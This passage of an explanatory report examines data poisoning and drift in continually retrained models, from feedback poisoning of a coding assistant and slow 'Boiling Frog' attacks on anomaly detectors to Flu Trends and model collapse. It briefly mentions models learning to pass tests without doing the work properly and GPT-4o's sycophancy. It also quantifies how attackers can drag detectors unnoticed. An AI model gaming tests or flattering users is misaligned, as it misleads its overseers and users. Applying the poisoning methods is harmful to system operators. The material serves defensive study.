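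To enforce a monthly limit, the company has to keep a record for a month of how much each account has contributed. The record need not include the prompts or the code, so a thief would gain little from it. To find out later which updates a hostile account affected, the company also has to record which accounts' data went into each update. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from, but describes such methods as still underdeveloped.

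Limits fail against someone who can open many accounts cheaply, and they also reduce the influence of honest people who use the tool all day. A company can raise the attacker's costs by counting only paying accounts, or by treating accounts that share a payment card as one. It can also ignore ratings when the user's own prompt supplied the text of the answer, as in the attack by Hillel and colleagues. This could work for a general chatbot, but people using a coding tool constantly paste in code they want the model to reuse, so the filter would discard much of their feedback.

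Waiting before using feedback gives a company time to find and remove suspicious accounts. It also helps the company judge the work better, because an edit still in place after a week is more likely to be sound than one that has lasted an hour. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about conversations in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal. The company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

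In Cursor's loop, delaying the use of feedback conflicts with the need for fresh data. After a three-day wait, the feedback would apply to a model about 14 checkpoints old. Cursor could keep the data current by leaving each checkpoint in use until its feedback had matured, but it would then release about two checkpoints a week instead of about 34. The loop may slow down anyway. Composer's users now typically react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. They expect that feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

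No practical delay would reveal every fault, because a security flaw in a program may go undiscovered for months or forever. To discourage insecure code, the company would have to check for it with security tools or reviewers and include the results in the reward.

Staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small group before everyone else, limits how many people a bad update reaches. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to add an early testing phase for some updates, with volunteers who would give direct feedback. For a model that learns from its users, a small first group also slows the collection of feedback. If only 5% of users receive the new checkpoint, it takes 20 times as long to collect the same amount of feedback on it. The small group also has to include people who will notice the fault, and in the GPT-4o test the first users mostly liked the update.

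A company can also rely less on users' reactions by training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one type, the agent receives a large set of tests and a codebase with a feature removed. An outsider cannot change the test results by approving a bad answer. However, the tests may be incomplete, and a model can learn to pass them without doing the work properly, both of which are known problems with simulated training.

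OpenAI also committed to blocking an update over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Testers need considerable time with a model to form such impressions, which is feasible when updates come every few weeks. With a release every five hours, a team that tested one checkpoint a week by hand would leave about 33 others to automated checks.

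## Telling slow poisoning from ordinary change

An operator who notices that a model or its data has changed still has to find the cause. The model should learn from the new records if they reflect a real change in what customers buy, but not if an attacker planted them. In joint guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies say that gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. They reason that attackers often try to alter a model's performance quickly and by a large amount.

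Some poisoning attacks work by doing damage that anyone monitoring the model would see. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes such an attack on SpamBayes, an e-mail filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker sends the victim messages that contain a whole dictionary. After the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats ordinary words as suspicious and blocks legitimate mail, until the owner gives up and switches it off.

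The rule is less reliable in other cases. The guidance's own examples of drift include a company merger and a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, and either could change the data overnight without an attacker. A backdoor may leave ordinary performance unchanged. An attacker who wants a monitored model to accept something harmful has good reason to work slowly, and researchers had shown that slow poisoning was possible long before the guidance appeared.

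### Extra traffic that grew by 5% a week

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector that watches traffic on a large computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in which measurements rise and fall together. It learns these patterns from past traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic departs from them. It should catch events such as denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods part of the network with traffic to make it unusable.

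The researchers used measurements taken every five minutes from Abilene, a network with 12 main connection points. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over one connection point and plans to flood a particular route the week after the detector is trained. During the training week, the attacker adds useless traffic to that route, and adds more when the route is already busy. The detector then learns to treat large swings in traffic on that route as normal.

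Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of the floods. That share doubled when the extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 4%, and reached 24% when it raised the volume by 10%. The researchers also tried a slower version, which they called Boiling Frog, in which the volume grew by 5% each week. After three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

Huang and colleagues compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The faster rates greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. An attacker who is willing to wait longer can therefore choose a rate that resembles the network's normal growth.

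Giving the detector more patterns to learn did not help. The group's later paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), replaced PCA with a related method that is less sensitive to extreme measurements. This makes each week's poison less effective, but it does not show whether a rise in traffic is legitimate.

### How far an attacker can drag an average

A simpler detector makes it possible to calculate how the amount of stored data affects a slow attack. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a method that security systems have used to find malicious web requests. The detector represents each request as a point, with similar requests close together. It computes the mean of n stored records and accepts only new records that lie within a distance r of that mean. It adds accepted records to the training data, which shifts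 the mean, and discards the rest.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies too far from the mean. They can't alter stored records, but they can send new ones, and the analysis assumes they know where the mean is. They do best by placing each new record at the very edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the malicious request. Each record shifts the mean and the accepted region slightly towards that request, so the attacker can place the next one a little closer to it.

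Suppose for now that every new record comes from the attacker. If the detector keeps all its data, the first addition is one record among n + 1 and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i additions, the total is

shift = r · (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)) ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n)

Each addition has less effect than the one before, because the store keeps growing.

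A detector that always holds n records has to remove one whenever it accepts another. If the record it removes lies at the current mean, the removal has no effect of its own, and every addition moves the mean by r/n:

shift = r · i/n

A rolling window removes the oldest record instead. Kloft and Laskov remark that this case is similar but do not derive it. The mean in fact moves faster at first. As a simplification, treat all the original records as lying at the starting mean. Once the mean has moved away from there, each original record holds it back a little, so removing one pushes the mean further forward. Over the first n additions,

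shift = r · ((1 + 1/n)^i − 1)

After n additions the mean has moved about 1.72r, compared with r under the previous rule. From then on the oldest records are the attacker's, and the mean's movement settles at about 2r for every n additions.

The table gives the approximate number of additions an attacker needs when n = 1,000.

| Shift needed | All data kept | Record at the mean removed | Oldest record removed |
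|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 200 | 180 | 170 |
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 | 2,700 |

For a shift of 5r, an attacker needs about 29 times as many poisoned records when the detector keeps all its data as when it removes a record at the mean. For a shift of 0.18r, the two numbers are almost the same, and real attacks may need only a small shift. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) compared normal requests to a research institute's web server with 20 known ways of breaking into such servers. The malicious requests lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted region.

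The 2010 experiments mostly used a different removal rule, which drops the stored record most similar to the new one. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of additions, even though this rule preserves variety in the data. The attacker succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the original records.

Long memory slows poisoning, but it also slows the detector's response to honest change. Suppose all genuine requests move to a new position, still within the accepted region, after a software update. If the detector starts with 1,000 old records and keeps all data, its mean moves i/(1,000 + i) of the way after i new requests, so it takes 9,000 requests to move 90% of the way. With a rolling window of 1,000 records, it takes 900. The mean of a detector with several million old requests would hardly move for months, and the detector could reject many genuine requests in the meantime.

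### Honest records as a brake

In practice an attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Let ν be the attacker's share of it, and suppose that honest records remain centred on the starting point. An attacker's record always pulls the mean forward by the same amount, while the honest records pull it back more strongly the further it has moved. The two forces balance when ν · r = (1 − ν) · shift, so the expected shift cannot exceed

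r · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the mean by about 0.05r, however long they continue. They would need to control 83% to move it by 5r.

Kloft and Laskov checked the limit by simulating one attack that needed a shift of 0.179r. The formula predicts that the attacker must control 15.2% of the traffic, and the simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. Across all 20 types of malicious request, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%, which is a lot of traffic on a busy site but not on a quiet one.

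The same balance applies whether the detector keeps all its data or only a recent window. How far the attacker can move the mean depends on their share of incoming records, while retention determines how quickly the mean approaches that limit. With a fixed-size store and a 5% share, the mean moves about 61% of the way to the limit after n new records.

The fraud ring from the earlier sections makes three of the payment processor's 100,000 daily payments, so it could hardly move an average over all of them. If the processor keeps a separate average for each shop, and the ring makes all three payments at a shop that has 30 a day, the ring's share there is 10% and the limit is 0.11r. Narrower models can describe their customers more precisely, but an attacker needs fewer records to influence them.

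The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept honest records. As the mean moves, some honest records on the far side fall outside the accepted region, so the detector discards them and they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator restore an earlier, safe version if the detector rejects more than a set share of honest records. If that share is 1% and the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the maximum expected shift rises only from 0.053r to 0.063r.

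However, this safeguard can do harm during real change. When customers' behaviour changes, an outdated detector also rejects honest records, and restoring an even older version makes the problem worse. The operator also needs to know which rejected records were honest, and cannot learn this from the detector.

### When an attack looks the same as a new reality

The brake works because honest records show where the mean ought to be. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines what happens without that protection. In the paper's model, batches arrive one after another, and the system updates its weights on each batch without access to earlier ones. To avoid losing what it has learned, the system uses regularisation, here a penalty for moving the weights far from their previous values. The defender chooses the penalty's strength and the directions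 in which it applies.

The attacker is a powerful one who knows the current model and the current batch, and can alter the batch before training. Hu and Duan classify attacks along three dimensions:

- Frequency. A frequent attacker poisons a fixed share of all batches, such as one in ten. An infrequent attacker poisons a fixed number of batches, however long training continues.
- Size. In an unbounded attack, the average squared size of the alteration grows at least in proportion to the total number of batches. In a bounded attack it grows more slowly or not at all.
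- Pattern. A shifted attack pushes the data in some direction on average. A non-shifted attack adds noise that averages out to zero.

They then asked whether the system could be sure of converging, which means that its error shrinks towards zero as more batches arrive.

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
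| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or non-shifted | Convergence with a check between batches |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Fast convergence with a specially chosen penalty |

The proof for frequent shifted attacks uses a model that learns a single number. Suppose that the number is the average payment at a shop, that the true value is $50, and that an attacker adds $2 to every recorded payment. After each batch the model updates its estimate:

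new estimate = c · old estimate + (1 − c) · value in the batch

This has the same form as the first section's warm-start formula, with c in place of ρ, except that the defender may choose a different c for each batch. The estimate approaches $52 if those choices let the influence of the starting estimate fade; otherwise, the model never fully corrects its starting error. No sequence of choices guarantees that the estimate reaches $50.

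A shop whose average payment has really risen to $52 would produce the same records as the attack. A rule that rejected the attack would therefore also reject the real increase, and examining the recorded payments more closely would not distinguish the two.

Frequent unbounded noise prevents convergence for a different reason. Averaging over 100 batches normally reduces the variance of random noise to a hundredth. If the attacker makes the variance grow as fast as the number of batches, averaging no longer removes the noise. A store can often prevent this by rejecting impossible values, such as a $10 million purchase at a café, but the same filter would not stop a steady $2 increase.

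These negative results are narrower than they may sound. Hu and Duan prove that in some situations no method of this type can guarantee convergence, but many attacks could still fail. Their definition of a frequent attack includes one that poisons every tenth batch, but their example poisons every batch and leaves no honest records to correct the model. They also assume that the true pattern stays the same, and real drift would make the defender's task harder.

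The result is better for frequent, bounded noise that averages out to zero. An attacker would concentrate the noise on the features that affect the model most, so the defender strengthens the penalty on those features and reduces how much each batch changes the model. The noise has no consistent direction, so its effect shrinks over time. Slow poisoning does have a consistent direction, so this defence offers no guarantee against it.

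### Comparing one batch with the next

Hu and Duan propose a task-to-task check for rare but possibly very large attacks, where a task is one batch of data. A simple alarm for unusually large changes in the weights would not show whether a poisoned batch may have pushed a good model away from the right answer or a clean batch may have moved a corrupted model back towards it. An operator who always rejected large changes could discard the correction and leave the model corrupted.

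Their check combines the last two updates in a way that cancels out the earlier model's influence on both. The remaining score reflects how far the two latest batches disagree. If the score exceeds a set multiple of the recent average, the system discards both updates and returns to the earlier model, because it cannot tell which batch was poisoned.

The check works without the old data, but it needs the three most recent models and a description of how sensitive each was to its batch. Storing this exactly takes roughly 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or three trillion for a million weights. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation whose storage grows only in proportion to p.

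The model provably converges when it learns a linear relation, every batch follows the same true relation and the attacker alters only the labels. If K of T batches are poisoned, the proven limit on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T. If K stays at 10 while T grows from 100 to 10,000, the limit falls to a hundredth of its original value. If the attacker poisons one batch in ten, K²/T grows with T and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

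They also tested the check on two standard sets of small images, splitting each into 100 batches and poisoning 10 at random. The check detected every attack, and the protected model was about as accurate as an unattacked one. In the test that used a pretrained model, accuracy alone did not clearly show when the attacks had happened, so an operator monitoring only accuracy would have missed them.

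The check suits the abrupt attacks that the agencies' rule describes. An attacker who shifts every batch by nearly the same amount produces similar consecutive batches. The practical version also compares each score with recent scores, so an attacker who gradually raised the scores might raise the alarm threshold too, much as the Boiling Frog attack changed what the network detector classified as normal. If a data feed switched from miles to kilometres, the check could discard the first batches in the new unit even though nobody had attacked.

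The theory leaves out the old data that a lake usually still holds. In the same experiments, iCaRL, which mixes saved clean examples from earlier batches into each new one, withstood the rare shifted attacks better than an undefended method based on regularisation. It did much worse under frequent noise. Old examples can keep one bad batch from changing a model too much, but their owner still has to decide whether they reflect current conditions.

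### Evidence from outside the training stream

Trusted reference data gives the operator a fixed baseline. In the Boiling Frog attack, comparing each week with the last shows three separate increases of 5%. Comparing the data with a sample from before the attack shows the total increase, about 16%. At 1% a week, the increase would take about 15 weeks to reach that total, but comparison with the earlier sample would still reveal it.

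Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, set the alarm threshold using a trusted batch from the start of training. They save a checkpoint before training on each new batch, then measure how much the training has changed the model's internal responses. If the change exceeds the threshold, they restore the checkpoint and skip the new batch. Unlike Hu and Duan's practical threshold, this one does not move with recent data, so a patient attacker cannot raise it. However, it may become outdated as legitimate data changes.

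Their attacker is much weaker than Hu and Duan's. It can corrupt only one batch, for example by blurring the images, and knows nothing about the model or the other batches. When the model learned from the batches in sequence, this still reduced its accuracy on material learned before and after the corrupted batch. When the researchers trained a model on all the images together, corrupting the same part of the data barely changed its performance on the other classes. This gives data lake owners a reason to retrain from scratch on stored data when an update looks suspicious, although the experiment used small images.

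The reference sample has to be older than the attack, as does a snapshot used to undo one. The payment processor could delete most payment records after 90 days but keep a small, verified sample for several years. This would expose far less information to a thief than keeping every record. Comparing new data with the sample would show how much the data had changed, but the processor would need other evidence to find out why.

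Labels from someone the attacker does not control can provide some of that evidence. Suppose the processor sees a gradual rise in expensive late-night purchases, and its model has begun to score them as safe. If investigators contact the cardholders and confirm that the purchases are genuine, the model has probably adapted correctly. A lack of chargebacks is weaker evidence, because the fraud ring never disputes its own payments.

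Checking payments at random would rarely find a small attack. A random sample of 1,000 payments would have only about a 3% chance of including any from the ring. Investigators would do better to check the records that contributed most to the change in the model. Those might still all be real purchases by real cardholders, in which case investigators would have to look for links between the accounts.

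Comparing sources can reveal such links. A genuine change in shopping habits will often appear at many unrelated shops, while the ring can affect only the shops where it buys. In the network experiments, the attacker controlled one of 12 connection points and added traffic along one route, so an operator could have asked why that route was growing when similar ones were not. The growth might have an innocent cause, such as a new customer at one end of the route.

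The processor can test a suspected source by training a second model without its records. If the suspicious change disappears, that source caused it. With 50 merchant groups and two-hour training runs, testing each group once would take 100 hours of computing, so the test is more practical after an alarm than every night. The test also requires lineage, which the NSA's guidance recommends keeping in a signed, append-only log.

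An attacker can defeat the comparison by spreading records across many sources that look unrelated, as with the Pravda network's websites. The comparison can also make an honest change look suspicious if it happens in only one place. For example, if a casino opens in one town, late-night payments may change there but not in other towns.

While investigators look into such a case, the processor can exclude the disputed records and keep training the model on the rest. If the change is real, the model will make more mistakes about that town's customers until the investigation ends. The processor can then add the records back, provided it has not already deleted them at the end of their retention period.

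## What happens when training data ages or fills with model output

Most gradual change in a store's data happens without malicious intent, but it can still ruin a model. Records become outdated as the world changes. A store that collects text or pictures from the web also gathers material generated by other models, so new models learn partly from old ones. A company therefore has a reason to discard old data as it becomes outdated, but also a reason to keep some of it as generated material spreads.

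### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from people's Google searches. The official US figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness. Google's estimates appeared one to two weeks earlier than the CDC's, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*.

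The review *Social media* describes how Google compared 50 million common search queries with past CDC flu figures and built a simple linear model from the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and only 1,152 CDC data points to match, some queries were bound to fit by coincidence or because they followed the seasons. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, rose and fell with the flu because both peak in winter. The developers removed such queries by hand, but the finished model still partly detected winter rather than flu.

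This weakness became obvious in 2009, when a new strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual flu season and the model missed the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google built a new model that September with data from the start of the pandemic. The new model tracked the second wave better, and Google then left it almost unchanged for four years.

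Google Flu Trends' estimates went from more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season to more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and they put the 2012–13 season's peak three weeks late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Google's changes to its own search engine are a more likely cause of the high flu estimates than news coverage, which is commonly said to have prompted healthy people to search for flu. News panics are brief, but the estimates stayed too high for two years. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led more people without flu to make flu-related searches. The evidence is indirect, because Google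 never published the 45 queries.

Google could have corrected the model with the official figures that the CDC released every week. A forecast based only on older CDC figures had an average error about a third smaller than that of Flu Trends. Adding the search data to those figures brought the error down to about half that of Flu Trends, so the searches still contained useful information.

### How quickly models and text lose value

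In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets to find out how common such ageing is. The models predicted hospital waiting times, flight delays, weather and share prices. In each of many thousands of trials, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on data from the year before it and tested the model on data from some time later. They divided the model's squared error on the later data by its error when new.

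Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although the study avoided datasets with sudden changes. On one weather dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. A company therefore can't set a retraining date from the age of the data alone.

The 91% includes models that declined mildly as well as those that failed suddenly. The datasets also lacked variety, since 15 covered airports and 11 covered shares.

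Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured how quickly training data loses value as it ages. They divided Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 by date and trained small language models on each period to predict the next word. They tested each model on posts from other periods, then calculated how much text from the test period would have given the same result. If 50 million words of old text worked as well as 40 million words from the test period, the old text had kept 80% of its value. The Reddit text lost half its value in about seven to eight years.

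Collecting more old text can't fully make up for this. Valavi and colleagues show that a model trained on unlimited text from an earlier time t still has an average prediction error, in today's text, of

H(P₀) + KL(P₀‖Pₜ)

H(P₀) is the unpredictability of today's text, which no model can remove. KL(P₀‖Pₜ) measures how much the word probabilities of the earlier time differ from today's, and adding more old text does not reduce it. A competitor with enough recent text can therefore do better than a company with unlimited old text.

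The half-life is an average for one website and one task. Most of what a model learns from a sentence, such as grammar, changes slowly, but the name of a country's prime minister can go out of date in a day.

Hospital data can age much faster. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records of 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Soon after each child arrived, their model estimated the chance of admission, and the sum of those chances was used to predict how many beds the hospital would need that day. They simulated five years of use under ten retraining schedules, six of which appear below.

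| Retraining | Ranking score (AUROC) | Average daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was admitted higher than a randomly chosen child who went home, so random guessing gives 0.5. The model that was never retrained still ranked children fairly well, but its bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, more than a quarter of the hospital's daily admissions. It increasingly underestimated how many children would need a bed. Its performance declined fastest after COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia in early 2022.

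Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining "non-inferior" to weekly retraining because the difference in bed error was not statistically significant. A non-significant difference does not prove that the two are equally good, but the gap was only 0.16 beds, and monthly retraining needed a quarter of the computing.

A hospital that tracked only AUROC could have missed most of this decline. The same caution applies to an apparent counterexample from Hong Kong. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that models trained on any single year from 2008 to 2017 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC above 0.85, and that 2013 data worked best. The old records were still useful for ranking patients, but the result does not show whether the models still predicted the right number of deaths.

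*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked a fraud detector that looks for unusual payments. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the original but also declined. Fraud became rarer during the steepest drop, which may explain part of the decline, because rarer fraud tends to lower F1 even if the detector works as well as before.

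### Changed inputs, changed relations and late labels

The right response to a decline depends on which kind of drift caused it. If only the inputs have changed, for example because more customers pay by phone, the model may need more examples of phone payments, but what it has learned about them is still true.

If the relation between inputs and answers has changed, for instance because thieves have started buying gift cards, a model trained on old records learns a pattern that no longer holds. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports an extreme example. Models trained on an early period later scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the same ranking measure, which is worse than guessing. Staff had become more skilled and managers had adjusted staffing, so signs that once predicted a caller would hang up tended to predict the opposite. Models trained on later data scored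 0.72 to 0.77.

Late labels can look like drift even when nothing has changed. The number of known frauds always seems to fall in the most recent weeks, because many cardholders have not yet reported them. Solozobov notes that labels in insurance can take months or years to arrive. The children's hospital could retrain weekly partly because it learns within a day or so whether a child was admitted.

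Researchers have tried to detect drift without waiting for labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, proposes a method for very large datasets. But like the monitors that Solozobov tested, such methods can detect only changes in the inputs, so the gift-card fraud would stay hidden until complaints arrived.

Input alarms can also go off when nothing important has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a set of supply-chain models in which every statistical test for drift was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough records, a test can detect a difference too small to affect any decision.

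### Why the newest data can be the wrong data

The newest records often have the least reliable labels, so retraining on a schedule doesn't fully solve the problem of ageing. Suppose that 100 of the processor's 100,000 daily payments are frauds, and that complaints arrive evenly over the 120 days after a payment. If the processor trains on the latest 90 days and counts every undisputed payment as genuine, it labels only 3,375 of the 9,000 frauds correctly, or 37.5%. A 30-day window has fresher payments, but the processor then labels only 375 of 3,000 frauds correctly, or 12.5%. Reports from investigators would raise both percentages.

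A short window can also miss rare events. If a certain type of attack happens twice a year on average, at random times, a 90-day window has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The chance is 85% for a 30-day window and 14% for a full year. Short windows can miss seasonal patterns too. When Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network on three months of weather data instead of a year, its error rose and fell with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

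Training on the full history avoids these gaps. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a finding that this was more robust than updating medical models on recent data alone. However, old records can then outnumber the new ones that describe current conditions. In a second Perth study, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), Williams, Sinha and colleagues retrained a model on all past data from another hospital. This reduced the average daily bed error from 7.42 to 4.02 with half-yearly retraining and to 4.48 with quarterly retraining (the abstract swaps the last two figures). The error still rose over the six years, and the researchers suggest that recent changes may have been too small a part of the training data.

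### Fixed schedules, drift alarms and weighting by age

A company can retrain a model at fixed intervals or only when an alarm goes off. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, the table gives the accuracy after a change in artificial data.

| When the model is retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that keeps recurring |
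|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When its error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detects drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best for sudden and gradual change, even though it ignored changes in the data. The error threshold often reacted to random noise and used up its allowed retrainings before the real change came. The statistical test often missed gradual change because error never jumped sharply enough. Alarms did somewhat better than the fixed schedule when conditions kept switching back and forth, but the difference was not statistically significant.

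These results depend on a tight budget of 5 to 20 retrainings per run, so they apply more to models that are expensive to retrain than to one that a company can afford to retrain every night. Dasari also assumed that labels arrive immediately and used a simple linear model. When that model was also updated after every example, the choice of retraining schedule made no practical difference. The processor's labels arrive too late for such updates, and *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that methods for learning from changing data generally assume immediate labels.

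Alarms are particularly hard to use for fraud detection. When Dasari tried the statistical test on a public set of 590,000 card transactions, false alarms used up every retraining in 51 of 54 trial settings, because frauds were so rare that the error rate fluctuated too much for the test. Nearly half the input features had shifted over time, but the model's accuracy did not consistently fall.

A fixed schedule also skips every second run if training and releasing a model takes slightly longer than the interval between runs and a new run can't start until the last one finishes. A nightly job that grows from 23 hours to 25, for example, would produce a model only every other day.

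Drift alarms also leave out the cost of retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add that cost to the cost of the model's mistakes and choose the schedule with the lowest expected total. If retraining costs $2,000 and would prevent $800 in fraud before the next retraining, it isn't worth doing, even if the data has clearly drifted. Their method forecasts how accurate the current and future models will be, and it beat existing methods on seven datasets.

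Sometimes data changes because a feed is broken, and retraining would teach the model the fault. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between retraining, alerting a person and restoring the previous model. It retrains only if it detects drift, has enough labels and can measure a decline, and it tests each new model on part of the live data before full release. The system did worse than simpler policies in some tests, although the researchers had expected it to match or beat them in all. When retraining was cheap, policies that retrained often did best. In the main test with corrupted data, the system restored earlier models but still did worse than policies that simply retrained. Its caution was worthwhile on only four of 13 data streams, and only when retraining was moderately expensive.

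Weighting by age sets how much each record counts once retraining starts. One rule halves a record's weight every 90 days, so a payment from a year ago counts about 6% as much as one from today. Old frauds stay in the training set without dominating it. But the rule gives the most weight to the newest payments, which have the least complete labels, so the processor would have to combine it with a waiting period or give recent undisputed payments less weight.

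Valavi and colleagues argue that weighting records well is better in principle than deleting old ones, since deletion amounts to giving every old record a weight of zero. But the best weights are hard to find, because they change as the dataset grows and the company has to use the whole dataset to estimate them. The researchers therefore suggest that discarding old data may be more practical. Deletion also leaves less for a thief to copy, whereas weighting requires the company to keep the old records.

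### When models learn from other models

Google's search suggestions changed the searches that its Flu Trends model relied on. Generative models can affect their successors more directly, because people publish model output and crawlers collect it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write an artificial dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next model on that dataset. Each later model was trained on the output of the one before, and the text deteriorated over the generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

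The researchers call this model collapse. The models first lose rare material, and later their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data. Chance alone can cause the early losses. If one sentence in 10,000 is about a certain subject and each generation's training set contains 10,000 sentences, a given set has a 37% chance of containing no sentences about it. A model that only reproduces what is in its training data would then never write about the subject, and neither would its successors. A short window can lose a rare type of fraud in the same way, but new cases may still enter the store from outside.

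In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. The two versions also differed in the number of passes through the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier experiments mostly discarded old data at each step, whereas the web keeps much of its old material as new material arrives. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. Each model generated as many new stories as the original collection held, and the next model was trained from scratch. The error rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers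 added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

The models in the second group also had more data to learn from, so the researchers tested a replaced dataset that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly. The amount of data therefore did not fully explain the benefit of keeping the original stories.

They explain the difference with linear regression, a method that fits a straight-line relation between inputs and numerical answers. The first model learns from real answers that contain some random noise. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After n generations, the expected error is

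if data is replaced: K · n

if data accumulates: K · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than 1.645 · K

Here K = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input features and T is the number of examples added in each generation. With replacement, each model keeps all the earlier errors and adds a new one of the same size. With accumulation, the data from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far. Squaring this gives a contribution of 1/i² to the error, which shrinks fast enough for the total to stay bounded.

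The table gives the error as a multiple of K.

| Generation | Latest output only, fixed amount | Latest output only, growing amount | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Even when all the data is kept, the error can end up about 64% higher than in the first generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because they define collapse as error that keeps growing. Shumailov and colleagues also count the loss of rare material as collapse. By that definition, one of the newer experiments showed some collapse. In models that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

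The two groups therefore disagree more about what counts as collapse and which conditions are realistic than about the experiments. Both found that keeping original data helps. Neither tested the mix of new human writing and generated text that a real crawler collects. The models were also tiny compared with commercial ones.

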